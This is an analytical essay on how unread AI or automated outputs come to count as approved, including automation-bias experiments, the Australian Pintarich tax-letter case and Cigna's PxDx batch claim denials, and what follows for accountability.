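# How unreviewed AI output comes to be treated as approved, and who answers for it

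## How an output nobody read comes to count as approved

Many organisations now use AI systems to draft medical notes, court filings, insurance claim decisions, official letters and software changes that a person should check before they take effect. Sometimes nobody checks them, and they take effect anyway. Tacit approval means treating the absence of an objection, an edit or a review as consent to an output. The practice is much older than AI and is sound in some settings. It goes wrong when an organisation relies on a person to catch errors and that person never checks the output.

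The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* outlines a typical workflow in which a university installs a system to handle messages from students who need support. The system assigns each message a category and a priority, drafts a reply and suggests a department. An employee sees a short summary of the case, with buttons to approve the draft, edit it or pass the case to someone else. Suppose a student writes that illness kept her from an exam. The system files her message under timetable questions and drafts a polite letter with the date and fee of the next sitting. The employee, who has forty cases waiting, glances at the summary and clicks "approve". The student pays for the resit, though she might have qualified for a free one.

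Nobody at the university decided to charge her. The outcome was settled when the software put her message in the wrong category, and the click only let the letter through. If there were no button, and the system sent every draft at five o'clock unless someone withdrew it, the student would get the same letter. The only person to have made a choice would then be whoever set the timer, perhaps months before she fell ill.

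### Release and hold defaults

The timer is a release default, a workflow setting under which an output takes effect unless someone stops it. The button is a hold default, under which an output waits until someone approves it. When staff are away or overloaded, a release default sends out letters that nobody has read, while a hold default leaves them in a queue. The delay can also do harm, since a student who waits three weeks for an answer may miss the deadline she was asking about. Pressure to clear the queue then pushes staff towards approving letters without reading them, so a hold default guarantees that somebody acts on each output but not that they read it.

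Public law has long had to choose between similar settings for officials who fail to answer. ACA-Europe, an association of the EU's highest administrative courts, sorts the rules into a negative model, in which silence counts as refusal, and a positive model, in which a claim that the authority has not refused in time counts as granted. Most legal systems have both. (The negative model is not quite a hold default: the applicant gets a refusal, not an open-ended wait.)

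An output that nobody read can come to count as approved by four routes:

- Automatic release, as when the five o'clock timer sends the letter.
- Batch sign-off, which means approving many outputs in one action without opening them individually: a supervisor ticks the box at the top of the list and sixty replies go out.
- Adoption of someone else's draft, as when a head of department signs a report that a colleague generated with AI, on the assumption that the colleague checked it.
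- A rule that whoever did not object has consented, as when an office circulates a new template and announces that it will count as agreed unless someone replies by Friday.

Batch sign-off and adopted drafts can both occur under a hold default, and both leave a real person's approval on file. An auditor a year later will struggle to tell them from careful review. Automatic release is less misleading in this respect, because it need not record anyone's name. The rule about objections is the oddest of the four, since it attributes an opinion to people who expressed none, but it is also the best established.

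### When silence is consent

Under Article 13(4) of the European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), which covers services in the internal market, a business that applies for an authorisation and gets no response within the time limit is treated as authorised. Lawyers call this tacit authorisation. The authority must fix the period and publish it in advance, and the period starts only when the applicant has submitted all the documents. If the case is complex, the authority may extend the period once, but it must give its reasons before the original period ends. It must also acknowledge every application and state the deadline, the means of redress and, where the rule applies, that silence will count as approval. Member states may make other arrangements for overriding reasons of public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties. Article 2 excludes healthcare, financial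 services and taxation from the directive.

The rule protects applicants from slow officials. It settles who bears the risk if no official examined the file, and it does not require anyone to pretend that one did.

NATO, the Western military alliance, uses silence for a different purpose. Its members make all decisions by consensus, after discussion and consultation (NATO, 2023), but national representatives cannot always give their government's authoritative position at a meeting. When they cannot, the Secretary General or a committee chair may circulate the proposal in writing with a deadline (Atlantic Council, 2024). The proposal counts as approved unless a member notifies the staff of an objection in writing before the deadline. One objection "breaks silence", and the text normally goes back to the committee.

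Silence under this procedure does not always mean agreement. The Congressional Research Service (2003), the research arm of the US Congress, observed that the procedure lets a government that opposes a measure avoid confronting its allies and shields it from press reports that it is out of step. It gave the example of Greece, which chose not to object over Kosovo because it knew that its allies wanted military action against Serbia. Greece still consented in a sense, since it had read the text and could have stopped it, but nobody could infer from its silence that it thought the policy correct.

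Open-source software projects, whose contributors are often volunteers scattered over many time zones, have a lighter version called lazy consensus. In projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a contributor describes a change on the mailing list and announces that it will go ahead in, typically, three days if nobody objects. This works partly because version control keeps the old code, so the project can undo a bad change. Apache does not allow lazy consensus for code changes in projects that require someone to review code before it goes in.

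These arrangements suggest five conditions for silence to mean anything. The person must know both that something is pending and that silence will count. They need enough time. They need to have the text itself and be able to understand it. A named person or body must have the power to object. Finally, objecting must take little effort and have few consequences for the objector. None of the three arrangements fully meets all five conditions. NATO's is weak on the last, because a letter takes minutes to write but the isolation may last for years. Lazy consensus is weak on the named person, because everyone on a mailing list can assume that someone else has looked. Tacit authorisation is weak on knowledge of the content, because the file may still be in its envelope when the deadline passes.

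The university's workflow does worse. The member of staff is notified and named as the person who can object, but sees a summary instead of the message and has forty cases to get through. If approval takes one click while rejection takes several steps or a written justification, as the University of Kent's piece warns, then objecting is also harder than approving, when it should be easier. The timer version may have nobody named to object. The student, who has the most to lose and is the only person sure to notice the error, is not told anything until the letter arrives.

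Even if a workflow met all five conditions, a reviewer's silence would not show that an AI draft is right. An ally's silence can bind the ally because consent settles whether somebody is willing to let a thing go ahead. A reviewer's job is to check the facts, such as whether the student was ill or whether the cited case exists.

### Why reviewers stop reading

The first reason output goes unread is its volume. Generative AI has made drafting much faster but has done much less for checking. In *Like drinking from a firehose*, Tate and Yang describe the effect inside organisations in 2026. "Content creators" who know how to prompt an AI tool produce proposals and reports, sometimes in fields they do not understand, and send them to experts for a "sanity check". A plausible 50-page report takes the creator 15 to 30 minutes, and the expert then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting it.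 The reviewer's share of the total work on an advanced draft used to be about 20 percent and is now more than 80. Some reviewers told Tate and Yang that they sometimes have to "let it go" because they cannot keep up. Experts burn out and leave, and the junior colleagues who may replace them are more willing to trust the text and sign it off quickly.

Tate and Yang draw on an industry panel and conversations with organisations, so their account shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. More systematic research by Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, points the same way. They observed a 200-person technology company for eight months and held more than 40 interviews. Ye told Counts, who interviewed her for the university, that AI did not free up employees' time. Instead, they took on more tasks, worked through their breaks and kept several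 AI processes running at once. Ye worries that constant switching and too little recovery can impair judgment and increase errors. The employees were using AI for their own work, but many also had to judge its output between other tasks.

Academic peer reviewers face the same pressure as reviewers inside a company. In interviews reported in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), peer reviewers said they check citations selectively, partly because their workload keeps growing and partly because they get no guidance on what to check. Selective checking misses some false references. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted after peer review at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably hallucinations, meaning false content that an AI system presents as fact.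 *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes checks that authors skip as a debt they pass on to reviewers. Some reviewers now also use AI to write their assessments, and agreement between one model's review and another model's text is not independent evidence that the text is correct.

Time targets have a similar effect, and there is evidence for this from outside AI. When patent examiners are promoted, their office allots them fewer hours per application. Naito reports that they then search less and grant more patents, which are less valid on average. Although the promoted examiners are, if anything, more experienced than before, they approve more applications when they have less time for each, presumably because a refusal takes more work to justify.

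Polished prose makes errors in AI output harder to spot. When a person writes a muddled paragraph, the thinking behind it is often muddled too, and experienced reviewers learn to slow down there. AI text reads just as smoothly when it is wrong, so reviewers lose that clue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a proposed set of working rules for teams that use AI, argues that machine output therefore gets less scrutiny than human work when it needs more. Bara adds that organisations adopt AI to take work off their most skilled people, but checking the output properly requires those same people.

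A reviewer who has opened two hundred drafts and found nothing wrong has reason to conclude that opening drafts is a waste of time. Naito notes that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of the errors that remain. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that each satisfactory use raises people's reliance a little, while severe failures may be too rare to reduce it again. The organisation is no better able than the reviewer to judge how often errors occur, because it hears mainly about the ones that somebody caught.

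If a model is good enough that checking seems pointless, it is often reasonable to leave minor, reversible outputs unchecked. For serious outputs, Naito argues that the absolute number of harmful failures matters, and that this number rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. An office that reads none of its outputs cannot tell whether this is happening there.

### Automation bias and the cost of saying no

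People also defer to machines when they have the time and information to disagree. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or despite evidence against it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen job applicants for 16 occupations alongside simulated AI models with racial preferences. Without AI recommendations, participants showed little bias. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them around 90 percent of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

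Choosing between applicants is a matter of judgment, though, and participants may have supposed that the machine had information they lacked. A larger experiment used a task with right and wrong answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 US crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a figure "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand, so they knew the location and type of each error. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong, depending on the group. The researchers scored only the remaining seven, four of which were wrong.

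Beck and colleagues varied two other things at random. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure when they flagged one as wrong. And half heard beforehand that the most accurate tenth would earn a £0.75 bonus on top of the £1.95 everyone got for the task.

Participants who had to type in the correct figure flagged fewer figures and let more wrong ones stand. This finding bears most directly on review screens where "approve" is one click and "reject" opens a form. However, the same participants also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66, though this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Requiring more effort to object therefore reduced mistaken objections along with justified ones. The two effects may cancel out in an emissions database, but not in a workflow where a wrongly approved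 letter does far more harm than an unnecessary second look.

Participants' attitudes made a meaningful difference, but neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three figures did. Among the 1,230 participants who had filled in a survey a week earlier, those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and those who liked automation let more through. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

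How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its kind:

| What the participant had to judge | Share who judged correctly |
|---|---|
| A figure with a spelling error, such as two digits confused | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or the wrong emissions category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the definitions printed on the screen | 31% |
| A correct figure that looked wrong without specialist knowledge | 21% |

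Participants were decent at proofreading but poor at judgments that required expertise. Their overall accuracy of 66 to 68 percent was only about 10 points above the 57 percent they would have scored by rejecting all seven figures without looking. Logging review times would not have identified the bad reviews, because participants spent about 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not.

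The reviewers were crowdworkers with no stake in the result, and professionals in their own field might do better on errors of substance. Other conditions made the reviewers' task easier. They had only ten items and no queue, they had the source table in front of them, and more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which should have kept them alert. The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it cannot show how much of the undercorrection was due to the suggestions and how much to the difficulty of the tables.

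### Nominal review and the accountability gap

These pressures can lead to nominal review, in which someone is recorded as approving content they did not examine. *LAAF* (2026), a survey and framework on accountability for AI applications, makes the same distinction between ceremonial and substantive review. It finds repeated warnings in the literature that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent enough. Kasneci and Kasneci call it "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer never had the practical capacity to judge independently. Whether the reviewer had that capacity affects how much they are to blame. A reviewer who has an hour and the full file but approves without looking is careless, while one given only thirty seconds and a summary has done what the workflow allowed.

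The record usually looks the same in both cases, and also when the reviewer read every word and found nothing to change. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a high share of outputs approved unchanged may reflect a strong model or a review that was only a formality. Approval counts alone cannot show which it was, though errors that surface later can, at least in hindsight. In *AI Output*, Hom (2026) recalls reports that well-known accounting firms had published material citing sources invented by AI, which the firms' own human review had not caught.

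Nominal review can be worse than openly having none. According to the University of Kent's piece, when staff must approve hundreds of low-risk recommendations, the presence of a human gives everyone a sense that somebody has dealt with the risk. A colleague further down the line who would have read an unsigned draft carefully will forward a signed one without that care.

It also makes it less clear who should answer when harm follows. An accountability gap exists when an output causes harm and the injured person has nobody they could fairly or practically call to answer for it. In the student's case, the software cannot answer for anything, the member of staff saw only a summary, and the manager who set up the queue never saw her message. Theories of responsibility disagree about which of these people, if any, owes her the fee.

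## A tax office letter that no official read (Australia, 2014 to 2018)

In May 2018, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, three judges of the Federal Court of Australia ruled on a letter that no official had read before it was sent. The taxpayer argued that the letter had waived most of the interest on his tax debt. The tax office replied that nobody had decided to waive it. The software was a set of letter templates into which officials typed data, not a language model. But any output that leaves an office unread raises the same legal question of whether an institution has decided anything when its letter announces a decision that nobody made.

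### How the letter came to be sent

Joseph Pintarich did not file his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 on time. On 10 November 2014 the tax office sent him a statement showing that he owed A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$821,000 was tax and A$335,000 was interest. Two weeks later his accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. Under the Taxation Administration Act, the Commissioner of Taxation may do this only if satisfied, for example, that the taxpayer did not cause the delay and took reasonable steps to limit its effects, or that special circumstances make a waiver fair. The Commissioner delegates this power, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an authorised officer in Hobart.

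The two men spoke by telephone in early December. Pintarich explained that a long divorce had tied up his assets and that he could raise about $820,000 against some land. According to Pintarich, Celantano told him that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". But Celantano wrote in a note at the time that the office wanted the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest, and he recorded telling the accountant much the same. Pintarich asked for the terms in writing so that he could take them to his bank.

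Celantano then typed the data into a "template bulk issue letter", one of hundreds of templates in the system. The system generated the letter and sent it from another location on 8 December, with a Deputy Commissioner's printed name on it. The office thanked Pintarich for promising to pay his "outstanding account" and agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. It called this a "payout figure" that included estimated interest up to that date. The sum was about $17,000 more than the tax alone and almost $318,000 less than the November total. Celantano had not seen the letter, and at the trial he could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it.

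Letters went out unless someone stopped them, and Celantano, who was best placed to stop this one, did not know that the sentence existed. Pintarich was unlikely to object to a letter that gave him what he had asked for. He showed it to his bank, which lent him the money, and he paid the full sum on 30 January. When his accountant asked in February about the request to waive the interest, Celantano answered that he was still considering it. The accountant replied that the bank had lent the money only because of the letter, and that his client could not borrow any more.

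| Date | What the tax office sent Pintarich | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2014 | Statement of account | $1,156,787.72 owing |
| 8 December 2014 | Template letter | $839,115.43 as a "payout figure" |
| 11 December 2014 | Updated account balance | $1,166,902.00 owing |
| 15 May 2015 | Refusal to waive most of the interest | $344,604.90 due in 14 days |
| 18 August 2015 | Second refusal, describing the December letter as "issued in error" | $361,222.47 owing |
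| 13 May 2016 | Partial waiver | Part of the interest still owing |

In the 2016 letter, the Deputy Commissioner conceded that the office had "erroneously advised" Pintarich that $839,115.43 would settle his debt, and gave this as one reason for waiving part of the interest. Pintarich wanted the rest waived too, and argued that the office had already used its power to waive interest in December 2014 and could not use it again. Both sides accepted that he would win if the December letter was a decision to waive the interest. A single judge found that it was not, and Pintarich appealed.

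### The mental-process test

All three appeal judges thought Pintarich had read the letter correctly. The trial judge had taken the figure to be the tax plus whatever interest would build up between December and the payment date. The appeal judges thought the letter read more naturally as an offer to settle the whole debt, because its heading referred to the income tax account, which included the interest, and a "payout figure" suggests a sum that clears the debt.

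Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, dismissed the appeal anyway. In their view, a decision to waive interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses the conclusion. The letter was an outward act, but no official had reached the conclusion it expressed.

The majority in *Pintarich* took the test from *Semunigus*, a 1999 refugee case. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to the registry staff, and further submissions from the applicant arrived later that day. Justice Finn had to decide whether the tribunal could still consider them. He held that making a decision involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then doing something that makes the conclusion final. Nobody doubted that the tribunal member had made up his mind, so the argument was about the final act. In *Pintarich* the missing element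 was the conclusion. The majority acknowledged this difference but saw no reason not to apply the same test.

Celantano had concluded only that Pintarich could have until 30 January to pay. The majority treated the waiver as a separate matter, on which he had reached no conclusion. He had not weighed the reasons for the request against the conditions in the Act. He did not think he had the power to grant it, because an internal policy capped waivers by officers of his rank at $75,000, though his legal authority had no limit. He kept considering the request for months afterwards. Nobody else had considered it in December either, so the power to waive the interest remained unused, and the office was free to make a less generous decision later.

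On this reasoning, it does not matter much whether an official reads the letter. If Celantano had decided to waive the interest and then sent the template unread, he would probably have met both parts of the test. If he had skimmed the letter and missed the sentence about interest, he would still have reached no conclusion about interest, so the letter would not have been a decision even with his signature at the bottom.

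The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and might leave people unsure whether they can rely on official letters. But they thought a mismatch between an officer's intentions and a letter was "unlikely to arise very often", and that an agency would usually need evidence to prove one. They added that the letter did not expressly mention the waiver request and was open to more than one reading.

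### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr would have allowed the appeal. He asked whether the official had acted within the agency's normal practices, and whether people outside the agency would understand the result as a decision. Celantano was doing his ordinary job when he deliberately caused the letter to be sent to Pintarich. He was responsible for Pintarich's request and had actual and apparent authority to grant it. The letter arrived days after a conversation about the interest and matched what Pintarich believed he had heard. In Kerr's view, nothing should have alerted Pintarich to a mistake.

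Kerr thought the template made no difference. If Celantano had dictated a letter, and a typist had got it wrong, and he had signed it without checking, Kerr thought he could not then disown it by saying he had meant something else. A court order is likewise a decision even if its wording differs from what the judge intended. Courts have procedures for correcting such slips, but the order stands until someone uses them.

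Kerr also denied that every decision needs explicit thought. He relied on *Polo Enterprises*, a 2015 Western Australian case in which two organisers applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The shire approved one, and the court held that it had also refused the other, although nobody had separately considered a refusal. The majority replied that approving one tournament necessarily excluded the other. That is a fair distinction, because Celantano could give Pintarich more time without waiving anything. Still, *Polo* shows that a mental process is not essential to every decision, and the majority conceded that their general statement might not suit every issue. Kerr did not accept that the extra time and the waiver were separate matters, since the payment arrangement had grown out of the waiver request. He found it artificial to treat the letter as a decision about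 the payment date but not about the interest.

He expected the majority's test to become outdated. Some Australian statutes already allowed computer programs to make decisions, and departments routinely used automated systems to make them in bulk. The expectation that a person has thought about each outcome "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", he wrote, and he doubted that cases like Pintarich's would stay rare.

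The dissent is easier to accept if we distinguish a legally defective decision from no decision at all. Kerr did not have to hold that the waiver was a proper use of the power. An agency that has made a defective decision can sometimes treat it as void and decide again, and the tax office might have argued that Celantano's mistake entitled it to do so. Instead, it argued only that there had been no decision, and Kerr thought it could not say that about a letter sent in its own name by an official with the authority to send it.

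### What each position costs

The majority have a good point about legal power. Parliament gave the power to waive interest to a Commissioner who is satisfied of certain facts, and nobody was satisfied of them in December 2014. If the wording of the letter were enough, a stock sentence would have given up more than $300,000 of public money without anyone considering whether Pintarich deserved it. The same reasoning could help someone who receives an unread refusal, because the agency would still owe that person a real decision. (It could also hurt them, since a right of appeal may depend on there being a decision to appeal against.)

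The recipient of a letter cannot apply the test. Pintarich could see the letter but not what Celantano had been thinking, and the best evidence of that came from Celantano himself. The less attention officials give to what they send, the easier it is for their agency to show that they concluded nothing. An agency can thus save money by not checking its letters, while whoever believes them bears the cost of a mistake. Pintarich was left with the loan, most of the disputed interest and an order to pay the tax office's costs of the appeal. Kerr added that the bank might have made a loan it would otherwise have refused.

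Kerr's approach protects people who rely on official letters, but it lets a template exercise a legal power. It also depends on the recipient having no reason to doubt the letter, and the evidence on this is more mixed than the dissent suggests. Celantano's notes record that he had told the accountant the waiver was still under review. Three days after the letter, the tax office issued a statement showing a balance of more than $1.16 million, and it sent two more statements before Pintarich paid. The Deputy Commissioner relied on these statements in 2016. They do not show that Pintarich misread the letter when it arrived, but a cautious taxpayer might have called the tax office before paying.

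Both approaches use the definition of a decision to settle what is largely a dispute about reliance. Contract law or estoppel might have suited it better. Estoppel can stop someone from going back on a representation after another person has acted on it to their detriment. The judges raised both at the hearing, and Pintarich asked to add them to his case, but he had not argued them at trial, where the tax office might have called different evidence in reply. All three judges refused, although Kerr thought the new grounds were "not without potential merit". The ruling therefore leaves open whether a person who relies on an unread letter can hold an agency to it without proving that anyone made a decision.

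### The High Court and the tax office's response

On 17 October 2018 the High Court refused Pintarich permission to appeal because his case had too little prospect of success. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called this a missed opportunity to reconsider what counts as a decision. She also disputed the majority's view that the problem would be rare, citing a journalist's list of 29 legal provisions, across 11 federal agencies, that expressly allowed computers to make decisions.

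A week later, senators questioned the heads of the tax office. *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that the Commissioner said the office needed to revisit its templates, and that Deputy Commissioner Robert Ravanello agreed the affair was "a bad look". Huggins reports that the Second Commissioner, Neil Olesen, made a similar admission and promised steps to make computer-generated letters reliable.

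Revising the templates is a sensible remedy for this kind of software. Letters made from a template reuse its stock sentences, so one careful reader can remove a misleading sentence from every later letter. That remedy is not available for a language model that writes each letter from scratch.

### Australian legislation in late 2026

Australia still has no general statute on automated government decisions. The pressure for one comes mainly from Robodebt, an automated debt-recovery scheme that wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing the government money. A Royal Commission found in July 2023 that the scheme was unlawful and recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises the public consultation on such a framework, which closed in January 2025. In July 2026 the government announced that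 the Attorney-General would lead the framework's development (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, has meanwhile introduced her own private member's bill, on 7 September. It would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let humans override high-risk ones and give people a fast right of review, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). A press summary on her website, *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), reports that at least 23 agencies automate decisions but only four disclose it on their websites, and that the government is unlikely to support the bill. A new Privacy Act duty to be transparent about automated decisions takes effect on 10 December 2026, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated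 decision making* (2026).

No general law authorises automation, so Parliament authorises it one scheme at a time. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the government's bills, advises departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that an automated system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision under legislation.

A law that Parliament passed on 19 August 2026 gave such authority to the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. The agency that runs the scheme handles more than 660,000 payment claims a day. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the agency's chief executive may arrange for computer programs to take certain actions, including some that involve "a state of mind being formed". The law then treats those actions as the chief executive's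 own, even though no person reached a conclusion on the individual case. The majority in *Pintarich* had looked for such a conclusion and found none.

Before automating a judgement, the chief executive must still work out the circumstances in which the answer is always the same and publish them in a written procedure. A program must be able to establish those circumstances objectively, and a human decides every other case. For example, the agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is "satisfied" that it arrived in time, which a program can check from the dates. The power initially covers grouping supports in older plans and handling payment claims, including rejecting them, but the minister can extend it.

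The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to keep the program within the law. If the agency already has to send notice of a decision, the notice must disclose that a program made it. A breach of either duty does not invalidate the program's action because, according to the department, doubts about thousands of daily decisions could interrupt people's support. People keep their existing rights of review.

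Even if these provisions had applied to tax, they would not clearly have helped Pintarich. The chief executive may replace a program's decision that is not "correct or preferable", and the replacement applies from the date of the original unless the chief executive chooses another date. The department presents this as a way to restore people to the position they should have been in, but the same power could undo a mistaken approval after someone has borrowed money because of it. The chief executive may consider the harm to that person when setting the date, so the person's protection depends on the chief executive's discretion. Agencies also generally don't need the new authority for software that only assists an official or sends out a notice, which is roughly what the tax office's template did.

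## Health insurance denials signed in batches (Cigna's PxDx system)

In early 2022, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received a letter from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, refusing to pay $350 for a blood test because it was not "medically necessary". He had bone pain, and the test, done the previous autumn, had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. The letter carried the signature of Cheryl Dopke, one of the medical directors, the doctors Cigna employs to review claims. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that she had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

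Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's denials were therefore held by default until a doctor signed them, and doctors did sign each one, but in batches.

### How a mismatch becomes a denial

PxDx is short for "procedure to diagnosis". A doctor's bill contains a code for the procedure and a code for the patient's diagnosis. For each procedure on the PxDx list, Cigna has decided which diagnoses make it medically necessary. Cigna Healthcare, the company's insurance business, says there are more than 200 for a vitamin D test. The software checks whether the diagnosis on the bill is one of those listed for the procedure. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the software flags the claim and puts it in a group for a medical director, who signs the whole group electronically. "We literally click and submit," a former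 Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 claims took about ten seconds.

Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, developed the system after joining Cigna in 2010. His team had built a similar one at UnitedHealthcare, another large insurer. An ordinary denial went through a nurse and then a medical director, which could cost a few hundred dollars, so before PxDx Cigna found it cheaper to pay small claims without reading them. PxDx let Cigna refuse those with the wrong code, still without anyone reading them.

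In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test that detects nerve damage, without review. In a company presentation that year, officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the saving depended on doctors not doing one. Cigna added the test to the list, although officials had acknowledged in the presentation that the change would "create a negative customer experience".

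Some executives wondered whether such fast denials were legal. A former official who helped conceive the programme told ProPublica that they thought it might fall into a grey zone, but that the legal department approved it.

### What an average of 1.2 seconds can show

According to internal documents that ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of physician time. Spending one minute on each claim would have taken about 5,000 hours, or about 15 doctors working full-time for the two months.

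A few people signed most of the denials. Dopke denied 121,000 claims in the two months, one colleague denied more than 80,000, and another denied more than 63,000. At the average pace, Dopke's total would have taken about 40 hours.

If the average of 1.2 seconds per claim is right, at most 2 percent of the claims can have received a full minute, so doctors cannot have read more than a small fraction of the files carefully. The time per claim could still have varied widely. A doctor who clicked through 99 claims at a fifth of a second each and spent 100 seconds on the next would average 1.2 seconds. Cigna called the figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions.

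The average review time doesn't show how many denials were wrong. If a plan never covers a chemical peel for a given diagnosis, a second may be enough to see that. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, a critique in the trade press, points out that Cigna paid for the other blood tests in the same order and that ProPublica did not report which diagnosis codes the doctor had submitted. Without those codes, it is hard to know whether Cigna's list was too narrow or the bill had the wrong code.

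Van Terheyden's appeal suggests that a denial can be wrong even when a doctor reads the file. A second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because his records showed no previous vitamin D deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Van Terheyden then went to an independent reviewer. Seven months after the test, the reviewer found that it had been justified, and Cigna paid.

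### Cigna's defence

Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster for about 50 common, relatively cheap tests and procedures, such as dermabrasion and vitamin D screening. The company said that the resulting denials make up less than 1 percent of all its claims, and that the review doesn't stop anyone from getting care because it happens after treatment. In an undated fact sheet, Cigna Healthcare added that it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that go through PxDx, that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code, and that the savings go to its clients, mainly employers.

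If the 94 percent held in early 2022, 300,000 denials imply about 5 million claims in two months. Paying most of those without a doctor's involvement is sensible, but Cigna could pay matching claims automatically and still have doctors read the rest. For procedures like the nerve test, there was also little to speed up, because Cigna had already been paying every claim without review.

Although Van Terheyden did get a bill, Cigna also argues that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial, because a doctor in its network should not bill them for the refused amount. In that case the doctor or laboratory bears the loss.

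In its formal answer to a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna (2025) denied that the system is an "algorithm", and its 2023 statement called it "software (not artificial intelligence or an algorithm)". Matching codes against a list involves no machine learning, but in the ordinary computing sense, a fixed procedure that turns codes into a result is an algorithm, however simple. The label also has little to do with whether a doctor examined the claim.

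The system's simplicity matters because somebody can check a list of codes in advance, much as a careful reader can check a letter template. Cigna makes roughly this argument in the scheduling report, saying that its medical directors could be quick because they relied on coverage policies based on peer-reviewed research. This argument seems to me to work only as far as the codes capture what matters about a patient.

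 Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even basic information such as race and gender.

Cigna says the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, but Muney told ProPublica that PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

Cigna compares PxDx to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, which also refuses claims without an accepted diagnosis code. ProPublica replies that Medicare's automatic system blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject them on medical grounds. The distinction matters because Cigna's letters gave a medical reason, and its plans specified who had to make medical judgements.

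### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023. In their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), six plaintiffs alleged that Cigna's policies promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director" but that PxDx made them instead. They brought two claims under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and one under California's Unfair Competition Law.

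Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Dale Drozd ruled on the request in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed on 31 March:

| Claim | Ruling | Plaintiffs who could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid benefits (ERISA) | Dismissed, because nobody had identified plan terms that covered their treatment | None |
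| Breach of fiduciary duty (ERISA) | Allowed for plaintiffs whose claims may have gone through PxDx | Dababneh, Rentsch, Abbas |
| Unfair competition (California) | Allowed for the same group, except that Rentsch had sued too late | Dababneh, Abbas |

Cigna's main argument against the fiduciary claim was that the plaintiffs' own allegations undermined it. They alleged that doctors used PxDx to deny claims in batches, which Cigna said meant that a medical director had made each decision. Drozd disagreed. He assumed, without deciding, that he owed Cigna's interpretation of its plans the greatest deference available, but he still held that the plans' plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

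The tax office won *Pintarich* by showing that no official had reached the conclusion in its letter. Cigna, by contrast, needed to show that its doctors had made the decisions they signed.

Drozd applied similar reasoning to a California law under which only a competent licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds per claim allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm. ERISA overrides many state laws that affect employee benefit plans, but not those that regulate insurance. Drozd held that the California law regulates insurance because it stops insurers from offering a lower premium in return for letting anyone or anything other than such a professional decide.

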